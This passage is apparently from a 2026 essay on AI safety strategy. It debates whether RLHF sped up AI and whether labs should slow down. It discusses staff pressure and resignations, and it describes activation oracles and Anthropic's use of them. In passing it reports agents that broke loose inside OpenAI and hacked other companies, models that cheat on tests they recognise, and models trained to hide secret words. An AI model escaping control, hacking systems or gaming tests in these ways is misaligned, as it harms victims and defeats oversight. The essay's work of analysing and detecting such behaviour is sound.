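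Ngo uses the InstructGPT result against him, but mistakenly assumes that the losing 175-billion-parameter model had already learned by imitation. It was plain GPT-3, so the comparison combines the effects of imitation and RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues report a more relevant comparison, in which contractors preferred InstructGPT to the imitation-only version about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage for RLHF, but it doesn't show whether the imitation-only version would have attracted nearly as many users, because someone who prefers one answer to another might have signed up for either chatbot.

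Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, raised another doubt, which Ngo mentions in a footnote. InstructGPT may have had an unfair advantage because OpenAI had trained it to please the people who then judged it. Ngo conceded in the comments that allowing for this could plausibly reduce the hundredfold figure a lot. However, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. So InstructGPT hadn't just learned the quirks of a few individuals, though it may have learned what paid raters like and other people don't.

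Two other comparisons came up in 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, gave some alarming answers early that year. Habryka accepted an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The second comparison was between two versions of GPT-3.5: OpenAI had trained the earlier one to imitate highly rated answers and the later one with a reward model. Christiano had seen tests that showed real but modest differences, but a commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the versions might also differ in their training data. Neither comparison isolates RLHF, so the 73% figure is better evidence than either.

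Habryka and Christiano also tried to estimate the damage. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that ChatGPT was responsible for $10 billion of it. Christiano at first found that figure unreasonable, but was probably happy to accept it once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. They still disagreed about how much this sped up AI. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the $10 billion to go more directly into building very general AI than most investment did.

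These guesses are about the effect of ChatGPT rather than of RLHF alone. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF sped up AI by at least four to eight weeks. In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Both wrote before most of the spending that followed ChatGPT, so I would not be surprised if both numbers were too low.

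Even the higher figure doesn't show that RLHF was a mistake. If, to pick a number for illustration, each extra month before powerful AI arrives lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, then a speed-up of four to eight weeks adds roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points of risk. RLHF was worth it if it lowered the risk by more than that in other ways. If each month lowers the risk by 1 point instead, the reduction from RLHF has to be ten times as large. Neither side has a reliable estimate of how much an extra month lowers the risk.

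### Would someone else have done it anyway?

Christiano expected somebody to develop RLHF sooner or later, but wanted it early so that researchers could start on the next steps. A reader replied that if others would have done it anyway, his work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that in most of science and engineering, the main effect of any work is to make things happen sooner. This seems right, but it applies to harms too, so a researcher who counts an earlier start on safety as a benefit must also count earlier investment in AI as a harm.

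It also matters who else would have developed RLHF. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic was the only capabilities lab besides OpenAI with its own RLHF process, and that many of its people had come from OpenAI. Ngo added DeepMind, where Irving brought the work with him. At all three labs, the people most likely to develop RLHF were worried about AI and could justify their own part by saying the others would do it anyway.

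Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three such teams could each build a method, and that if one held back, the other two would finish it a month later. Each team would be right that holding back alone gains only a month, but if all three held back, the method might take another two years. Christiano doubts that the alignment researchers had this much control. He thought Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka did not find this example convincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to a forceful argument against it. Christiano's argument is stronger for the earlier technology. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Alec Radford at OpenAI introduced the training method that GPT models use. According to Christiano, neither had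 anything to do with alignment.

Ngo concludes from this history that people should be very sceptical of arguments about marginal impact, which hold that some work is good given what everyone else is going to do. He compares them to an investor's claim that the stock market is in a bubble but that he will sell your shares before it bursts. The investor's success depends on what everyone else does. Ngo wants researchers to choose as if they were choosing for a much wider group of people, to state the beliefs that their decisions depend on, and to admit it publicly if those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

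One such argument concerns overhangs, which are gaps between what AI can do and what it could quickly do if people made full use of the resources they already had. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer, so progress would be slower at first and more abrupt later. Ngo objects that people worried about safety have used such arguments to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would slow progress later, but that nothing will be left to slow it if they speed up everything.

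In reply to Ngo's general objection, a commenter said that the overhang argument is about how quickly AI improves once it is nearly dangerous, not when it gets there. If AI gets there early, the world will have fewer chips, so AI may improve more slowly from then on, and researchers may have more time with models worth studying. This reply is reasonable, but the commenter also granted that impressive demonstrations can attract more money for hardware, which undermines the argument. ChatGPT was an extremely impressive demonstration, so the overhang argument is a poor defence of RLHF in particular.

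The claim that RLHF sped up AI is also a claim about what would otherwise have happened, so anyone who follows Ngo's rule and refuses to weigh such claims has to give up some of the case against RLHF as well. Commenters told Ngo that if he wanted to discredit the current approach for its harm, he should say how large that harm was. He replied that the question was too hard to settle, and that he was more confident that people had been rationalising. One commenter also preferred a community that reasons imperfectly about consequences to one with norms so strict that they rule out many plausible plans. I think the rule works better as a reason to demand strong evidence for counterfactual claims than as a ban on them.

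Ngo softened his view of RLHF after someone showed him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts most work of this kind, had praised a follow-up paper that used RLHF to train models to summarise text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured how badly it did. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

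### What the speed bought

If RLHF brought powerful AI a few weeks closer, its defenders need to show what alignment gained in return. Christiano's main answer was that it would let researchers start on harder problems. Ngo replies that, to a first approximation, they never moved on to those problems, and that Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems instead of finding principled ways for people to check what AI systems do.

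Christiano admitted in 2023 that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundredth the size of those they turned out to need. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well even with GPT-3. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said the most compelling argument against his work was that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that worked at a smaller scale. I find this more damaging than the estimates of weeks, because it weakens the benefit that was supposed to justify the speedup.

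Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check), gave the most detailed defence in the comments on Ngo's essay. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano and ought to change course if they had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will make the products easier to sell. Showing that alignment work sped up capabilities is therefore not enough to condemn it.

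Marks also listed three ways in which today's models are better than they might have been, and he thinks alignment research probably contributed to each. The models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also useful for tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, including investigating how other models behave. He also defends starting with RLHF on scientific grounds, arguing that without a simple method for comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether debate worked or whether all the benefit came from the human ratings.

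Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of this to luck. Marks accepts that luck played a large part and asks for a more careful accounting of the benefits, which nobody in the exchange provides. InstructGPT's lower rate of made-up answers shows that RLHF improved the models of 2022, but the argument is about whether RLHF lowered the risk from much stronger models.

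Irving, who did as much as anyone to bring this work to DeepMind, later left for the UK's AI Security Institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he writes that technical safety work in labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. He still thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but he "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

### When only careful labs adopt

So far the worry has been that every lab adopts the same profitable work. There is a separate argument about safety work that costs something, and it says that publishing such work can raise the risk even if the work does exactly what its inventors hoped. It has four premises:

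- Labs with more capable AI improve their AI faster, because they attract more investment and have better models to help with research.
- Labs with higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
- Reckless labs are more likely than cautious ones to cause a catastrophe.
- Without regulation, cautious labs adopt more of the available safety work than reckless labs do.

If all four hold, new safety research slows the cautious labs but not the reckless ones. The reckless labs take the lead, and their more capable models then help them extend it.

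Suppose a careful lab is 5% ahead of a careless one, and both would otherwise improve by 10% a quarter. The careful lab adopts safety measures that slow its progress by a tenth, so it improves by 9% instead. The careless lab overtakes it in the sixth quarter. If the measures slow its progress by only a fiftieth, the careful lab improves by 9.8% a quarter and keeps its lead for nearly seven years, by which time something else would probably have decided the race. So the argument holds only if safety measures slow the careful lab enough to erase its lead before the race is decided.

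The measures also make the careful lab safer, and this has to go into the sum. Say the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab builds powerful AI first and 20% if the careless one does, and that the careful lab has a 60% chance of being first. The total risk is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

Now the careful lab adopts measures that cut its own risk from 10% to 6%, but the delay lowers its chance of being first to 40%. The total becomes

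0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 20% = 14.4%

The research worked, but it has made the world slightly more dangerous. If the delay lowers the careful lab's chance only to 50%, the total is 13% and the research was worthwhile. With these numbers, the research breaks even when the careful lab's chance is about 43%.

If adopting the work takes no extra resources, it doesn't slow the careful lab down, so the second premise fails for that work. The fourth premise probably fails too, because the careless lab has little reason to refuse it. Uneven adoption is therefore a problem only for methods that take extra resources. Methods that improve the product avoid this problem because every lab wants them, but they speed up every lab. A method that takes almost no extra resources and gives no commercial advantage would avoid both objections, though labs would need some other reason to adopt it.

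The second premise has also looked weaker since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic saw no need to. A lab that skimps on safety may lose more time to accidents than it saved. But this protects the careful lab only if the accidents are early and serious enough to make the careless one stop.

### Faults that might have served as warnings

A chatbot that insults its users or an agent that breaks into another company's computers gives the public a reason to worry. Some critics argue that alignment researchers who fix such faults remove warnings that might have led to a pause. One commenter on Ngo's essay argued that a lab can't release a model it can't align, and without revenue from that model it will struggle to build the next one.

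Another commenter, Raemon, argued more carefully that labs will eventually work on the obvious problems without encouragement, because customers and politicians notice them. On this view, solving those problems early just brings forward the moment when AI gets dangerous, and leaves fewer years to work on the problems that are hard to see. A reply pointed out that a fault may be obvious enough for a lab to want to fix it, but not nearly obvious enough for the world to agree to stop developing AI. If so, leaving the fault unfixed doesn't guarantee the extra time that critics hope for.

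Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, calls it naive to think that labs would have to slow down if they couldn't align their current models. He expects them to find crude tricks that seem to work but fail disastrously in situations unlike the tests. He strongly favours a slowdown, but says labs won't slow down without regulation because too much money depends on releasing the models. On this view, critics are wrong to compare alignment research with a pause, because without the research labs would keep releasing models with worse fixes.

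Christiano had made much the same argument in 2023. He thought developers could cover up most of the problems RLHF addresses with cruder methods. He considered it unreasonably optimistic to expect superficial faults to force anyone to find deep solutions. He said that deliberately leaving AI worse at doing what people want was like lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones.

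A reader, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, asked Halberstadt what would follow if today's prosaic alignment already consisted of cheap tricks. He replied that his argument would be moot if better techniques made models no safer than worse ones, but that this was "blatantly false". He would support work that only moved a model from 90% to 99% safe.

That improvement could be very good or quite bad, depending on which failures it removes. Going from 90% to 99% cuts failures by nine tenths. If serious failures become rarer along with minor ones, people face less danger, though they also lose some warnings. But if the work removes only minor failures, the danger stays the same and fewer people see it coming. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on tests it can recognise may do nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers who want to answer the critics should therefore test their methods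 in situations the training didn't cover, and publish the failures.

Christiano points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study what goes wrong. Specialists would still have the evidence, but it's unlikely to have the political effect that critics want. OpenAI, for instance, paused training only after the Hugging Face breach, not when its own staff saw the earlier warning signs. The pause supports the critics' belief that public failures can slow a lab down, but OpenAI soon resumed training, which is closer to what Halberstadt would expect.

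## The case for slowing AI, and whether adoption is the only way to influence developers

A pause of a few weeks, like OpenAI's in 2026, gives alignment researchers very little extra time. Some people who worry about AI want a pause that lasts for years. They think that without one, researchers won't finish anything good enough in time, so it hardly matters whether labs adopt alignment work. They would rather persuade governments to stop or slow development of the most capable models.

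### Why MIRI put policy ahead of research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came to this view after about twenty years of work on alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In 2017 it began a new, more engineering-heavy research programme. By the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who was running the institute, judged that this programme had "largely failed".

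In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI called it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Its first objective became an agreement among the world's major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* describes the halt it hoped for as lasting "a very long time". Communication with the public would support the push for an agreement, and research would probably get less priority than either.

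MIRI had changed its mind about both research and politics. It thought people knew vastly less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than the task was likely to require, and that most of the field wasn't working on the core difficulties. It also expected to have little time. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. MIRI had long had more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, but after ChatGPT came out, the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking those present for their probability of doom.

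MIRI wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Someone can agree with MIRI about treaties and still prefer research, because the choice depends on how much one more person or dollar would improve each one's chance of success. Suppose a million dollars raises the chance of a lasting halt by 0.01 percentage points and the chance of solving alignment in time by 0.001. Then the money should go towards a halt. Someone who accepts the first figure but puts the second at 0.05 should fund research instead.

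Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the strategy statement. She expected to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at labs and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She wanted MIRI to keep doing research but shift it towards work that supports regulation, such as safety standards.

Readers had other doubts. One thought that someone might well solve alignment within ten years, since only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches and many of them shared the same assumptions. This reader pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein made it unnecessary. Another worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment was very hard and the field then seemed to make progress, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. This could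 happen even if the progress was fake, because most people couldn't tell.

MIRI has not softened its position since. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, marked the first anniversary of the book of the same name by Yudkowsky and Soares (who posts as So8res). They described the agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and began hacking other companies in July, and asked readers for "all hands on deck".

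People who are more hopeful about research may also want to slow AI down, so that the research has time to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that labs should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He knows that delay also does harm. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure.

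Katja Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), thinks the people she talks to worry far too much about this kind of harm. She considers the stakes of over-regulating AI minuscule next to those of under-regulating it, and doubts that a society that stopped developing AI would fail to start again. A rough calculation supports her view. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, about 0.75% of the people alive would die during a year's delay. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. But it is hard to know whether any particular law or campaign would lower the risk by that much, or at all.

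In AI Impacts' earlier *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace argued that this kind of uncertainty shouldn't count only against slowing AI. She observed that alignment researchers take on enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm, but people tend to stop discussing slowing AI once its difficulty comes up.

### Herd and cousin_it on where the effort should go

*How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026) is a debate between Seth Herd and cousin_it (a username). As in an earlier debate, they exchanged statements in private, revised them in response to each other, and published the final pair once both agreed to stop, on 28 November. This time they convinced each other on many points, and their positions moved a good deal closer.

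cousin_it argued for more effort on slowing AI. According to Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a summary that an AI model wrote for a humorous news site, the argument was that activism to slow the race is undervalued and should get some of the money that now goes elsewhere. Labs move faster than the rest of society, so society needs the time. And people can make a product safer without working on it. Ralph Nader, the American campaigner who attacked carmakers' safety record in the 1960s, never worked on car technology, and cars got safer.

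Herd answered that it depends on the project. A funder can't decide whether to back a particular method based on an argument about alignment in general, and the same is true of activism. The post includes simple mathematical models and links to a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates.

A simple model, though too crude for funders to rely on, shows what such estimates have to cover. Suppose 2,000 people will work on alignment for the four years before powerful AI arrives, for a total of 8,000 researcher-years. Hiring another 200 people for all four years would add 800 researcher-years and cost $400 million, at $500,000 per person per year. Delaying powerful AI by 0.4 years, or about five months, would also add 800 researcher-years, because the original 2,000 people would work for longer. A $400 million campaign with a 10% chance of achieving a four-year delay would therefore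 add as many researcher-years, on average, as the hiring.

This comparison leaves out a lot. The delay also gives governments, companies and the public more time, which favours the campaign. A delay that applied only to the most careful labs would be worth less, or could do harm. And if today's alignment research has no bearing on much more capable systems, 800 more years of it are worth little, however the money buys them. Herd's own top priority was for people to work out whether today's results predict anything about superhuman systems, because he thought they were mostly guessing at present.

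The two also discussed the worry that alignment work removes useful warnings. One of the statements likens holding the work back until after a scare, then doing it at the last minute, to "playing chicken with the headlights out". The comparison is apt because the plan needs a warning bad enough to stop the race but early enough to leave time for the research, and nobody controls which kind of warning comes first.

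By the end, cousin_it and Herd both wanted people to work urgently on alignment, on slowing AI, and on better models for choosing between the two. They seem to have disagreed mainly about what to do before those models exist. cousin_it would move some money to activism now, whereas Herd would first ask which project would lose the money and which would get it.

### Whether a careful lab should stop on its own

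Funding both approaches makes sense only if one doesn't undermine the other. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Against SURA* that one form of slowing does. The post criticised campaigns for labs to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and for staff who worry about AI to quit. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander would most like a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore places much of his remaining hope in labs that take alignment seriously, and thinks such a campaign would weaken those labs.

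Alexander's fallback is for the careful labs to build a lead over the others and use it to make their AI safe before anyone catches up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to an ordinary race, in which each side believes it is the good one. Alexander replies, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that he also wants the careful labs to agree on a pause among themselves if governments don't. But he doesn't think the better side should surrender when bargaining fails, any more than Ukraine should. Pace instead compares the careful lab to a company that used to work on safety and is now building its own doomsday device on the grounds that its people are more upstanding.

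Mowshowitz thinks many of the disputed actions help with both plans, and that reasonable calls for a unilateral stop would probably help even with the fallback. A proposal by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving makes this easier to believe. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he describes a lab that stops capabilities research on terms it sets itself, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its rivals don't pause too. A hypothetical lab with 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 alignment researchers could move 500 of the capabilities researchers to alignment for six months. That would add 250 researcher-years, as much as its alignment team does in two and a half years, though the newcomers would need time to become useful.

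Irving also sees a weakness in a conditional pause. The lab has to promise to act on its reading of what rivals are doing, and companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence.

### What laws have changed so far

The success of campaigns to slow AI depends partly on whether anything besides a useful method can influence developers. If the premise is right in its strong form, that only useful methods influence them, then MIRI's plan is hopeless.

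Laws now regulate some of what frontier developers do. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. Neither law requires a particular alignment method. OpenAI and Anthropic had published risk management plans before California required them, so it's hard to show that California's law changed how they train models.

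The prospect of stricter law has had a more visible effect, though mostly on lobbying. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that companies now see some regulation as inevitable and try to shape it rather than simply resist it. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress, because under Anthropic's draft the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk.

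A company that supports a weak law to avoid a stricter one has responded to pressure, which is evidence against the strong premise. But supporting the law does not itself make the company's models safer. The effect on safety depends on what the final law requires and whether anyone enforces it.

### Outside evaluators and bad publicity

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what an outside evaluator can add to a company's own account. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that only when METR published its investigation in August did the public learn that things were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied.

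Altman promised closer access the following month, so the evaluators' own work seems to have helped create the publicity that led to the promise.

It's harder to credit publicity with OpenAI's changes to training and monitoring, because the company was also dealing with angry victims, possible legal trouble and models it couldn't contain. Any of these might have been enough to prompt the changes. Even with publicity, evaluators still need the company's permission. A legal right of access would make them less dependent on the company's current interest in looking open.

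### What employees have changed

In the clearest cases of pressure changing a developer's behaviour, the pressure came from its own staff. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

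An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying the company bases its policy positions on its view of its own technology and how fast it is advancing. Curi's sources also credit political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Staff pressure was probably one of several causes. The $25 million is more convincing evidence of its influence than the rest, because the researchers had objected to that specific group.

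Leading researchers can press their employers like this because they are very hard to replace. Labs have competed for the most sought-after of them with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition for "pacing the frontier". That would be a lot of people to replace, even if most are less exceptional than the leading researchers.

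Some employees have put pressure on developers by resigning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his criticism. Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down came out soon afterwards. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk quickly signed on, Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Amodei gives his own reasons for the essay, starting with how drastically AI has sped up since the summer, so the resignation may have affected its timing more than its content. The essay was only a call to slow down, and by late October OpenAI was training its newest models again.

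David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

OpenAI has shown that it can push back. In early October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust, saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* says the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says OpenAI's complaint was about the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the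 three said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals give its remaining safety staff reason to be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Embedded evaluators rely on employees to explain things to them, so the dismissals may have weakened pressure from both employees and evaluators.

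### Whether worried people should work at the labs

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The next month, Halberstadt (2026) gave the opposite advice in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* He pointed out that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If someone who worries about extinction turns down an alignment job, he argued, an equally good engineer who doesn't worry about it will take the job, and the lab won't slow down at all.

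A commenter replied that this was a reason to stay away, because if the replacement will do the job just as well, the worried person is free to do something else. The commenter thought that teams at METR and Encode, an advocacy group, probably reduce extinction risk more per person than the alignment teams at most labs. Those groups are also short of talent, and probably only someone who cares about extinction would take their jobs.

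Halberstadt answered that two equally talented people won't choose the same research. Someone who doesn't worry about extinction will be more inclined to fix whatever is blocking the current model's release, even if the fix teaches nothing about stronger models. His advice was also for people whose alternative is an ordinary software job, like his own. He told those who already had a more useful safety role outside to keep it.

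Halberstadt admits in a footnote that the argument is hard to limit to alignment jobs. Capabilities teams would also find another good engineer, so the same reasoning might justify worried people working there. He has no clear-cut answer, and relies partly on his judgement that frontier capabilities research is obviously bad while prosaic alignment is a borderline case.

He also says that insiders have more influence, and that resigning carries more weight than never having applied. This is true of some people, but less clearly of those he has in mind. The researchers in Curi's report have influence because the lab can't quickly replace them, but an engineer it could replace the next day has little to threaten it with. So a famous researcher has the strongest reason to stay and bargain, or to leave publicly, while a typical new recruit should count mainly on the difference their own choice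 of research will make. Recruits can gain some of the same influence by acting together, as Halberstadt recommends. He also advises them to announce their red lines before they start, so that friends can hold them to account.

Herd and cousin_it discussed how many lab employees should quit. In Barlark's summary, one of their statements suggests that ideally fewer than 5% of the labs' alignment workers would quit loudly, and more people would do so from capabilities work. The public learns from a few such resignations that something is wrong. But if all the worried people leave, only the optimists remain to advise the company, which Herd considered a serious drawback. It matters who is there to make safety decisions, as when the people on call at OpenAI in June decided not to stop a suspicious test.

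### How research and pressure support each other

Carmakers could already fit seat belts when Ralph Nader campaigned for car safety. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, and regulators could then require a device that engineers had invented and tested. AI safety campaigners can't propose an equivalent, because no one has a proven method for aligning a system much more capable than people. As long as nobody knows how to make such a system safe, a law requiring developers to do so would amount to a ban. MIRI wants a ban, but most legislators would probably rather require a plan and some tests.

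Research can give regulators more to require. In his dissent, Thiergart called for work on how to regulate using scientific measurements, and said this work needed people outside the labs. Suppose a law forbids releasing a model that deceives its developers. Without a good test for deception, a regulator can only ask the company whether its model is deceptive. If researchers develop a test that an outsider can run and that a model can't easily fool, the regulator can test the model directly.

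A rule can also get labs to use methods they would never choose, such as one that makes every company's product slightly worse. Researchers who write only for labs may drop such a method early, although it could be one of the better ones to have ready after a disaster, when lawmakers want something to mandate. But once a law names a method, companies may do only what the law requires, even after researchers have found ways for models to get around the method.

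Pressure on developers to slow down also needs evidence of risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities: building new levels of AI safely, judging how risky a given development is, and holding development back when safety requires it. The third depends on the second, because a government or lab that can't tell when a model has become dangerous doesn't know when to stop or when it can start again. Someone has to do the experiments that show the danger. METR's investigation was research of this kind, and it had its effect without any lab using it to train a model.

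A pause would in turn make alignment research more useful, since methods that take years to develop could be ready in time. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect even that to be enough. According to a footnote in MIRI's statement, they think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Someone who agrees with them has little reason to fund today's alignment research for the methods it might produce, but would still want studies that persuade governments to stop AI development.

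## What developers have taken up from outside researchers

Campaigners and employees have changed some of what developers do, but outside researchers mostly depend on developers choosing to use their work. RLHF is a poor guide to how likely that is, because people inside the labs developed it and built the products that used it. A better source is system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to explain how they tested them. Anthropic's system cards often name the papers behind a method, so most of the documented cases come from Anthropic.

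### Activation oracles

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry the information it uses to choose its next words. Researchers can copy these numbers but can't read them. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. Adam Karvonen led the project as a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Owain Evans of the nonprofit Truthful AI and Sam Marks of Anthropic jointly supervised it, and three more of the eleven authors worked at Anthropic.

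The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers give the original model some text and copy its activations from a middle layer. They then ask the oracle a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and put placeholders in front of it where the copied activations will go. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the copied one, the oracle carries on with

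h + |h| × v / |v|

The scaling gives every copied activation, wherever it came from, the same strength relative to the oracle's own activations. The oracle learns to use this input from about a million training examples. In some, it answers questions about the instructions a model was given. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it guesses the words just before or after the ones it has activations for. Training takes little compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it took the equivalent of 90 hours on a single high-end chip.

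One test used twenty models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions, its lead was smaller, 59% to 52%. These are good results for a tool that nobody had trained on models with secrets. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a simple prompting trick worked better than looking inside the model.

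Oracles also make things up. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often guessed wrong, and that it usually gave an answer anyway because they hadn't trained it to express uncertainty. Even a right answer can mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). Such an answer reveals nothing that a person couldn't have learned by reading the text. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this by training models on facts about invented people and then showing them only a name. The oracles got 14% of the facts right on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, so they were reading something that wasn't in the text, though not reliably.

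### From the fellowship to Claude

Anthropic was using a version of the tool within about two months. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes training an oracle on an early copy of that model, "building on our work in Karvonen et al." This oracle took one activation at a time and wrote a few paragraphs about what the activation seemed to represent, rather than answering questions.

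Anthropic had also changed the training, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explained that May. One model writes a description of an activation h, and a second model has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is r, training pushes both models to reduce

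|h − r|²

The two models can learn from almost any text because nobody has to know the right description in advance. After training, the second model could use the descriptions to recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of them. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot, and had it write the second. The description suggested that by the end of the first line, the model already planned to finish the rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the edited text back into activations and fed Opus 4.6 the difference from the original. About half the time, the model then used another word instead of "rabbit", most often "mouse" or "house".

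The tool found at least one fault that any company would want to fix. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from weak evidence that the user wasn't a native English speaker. This led staff to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

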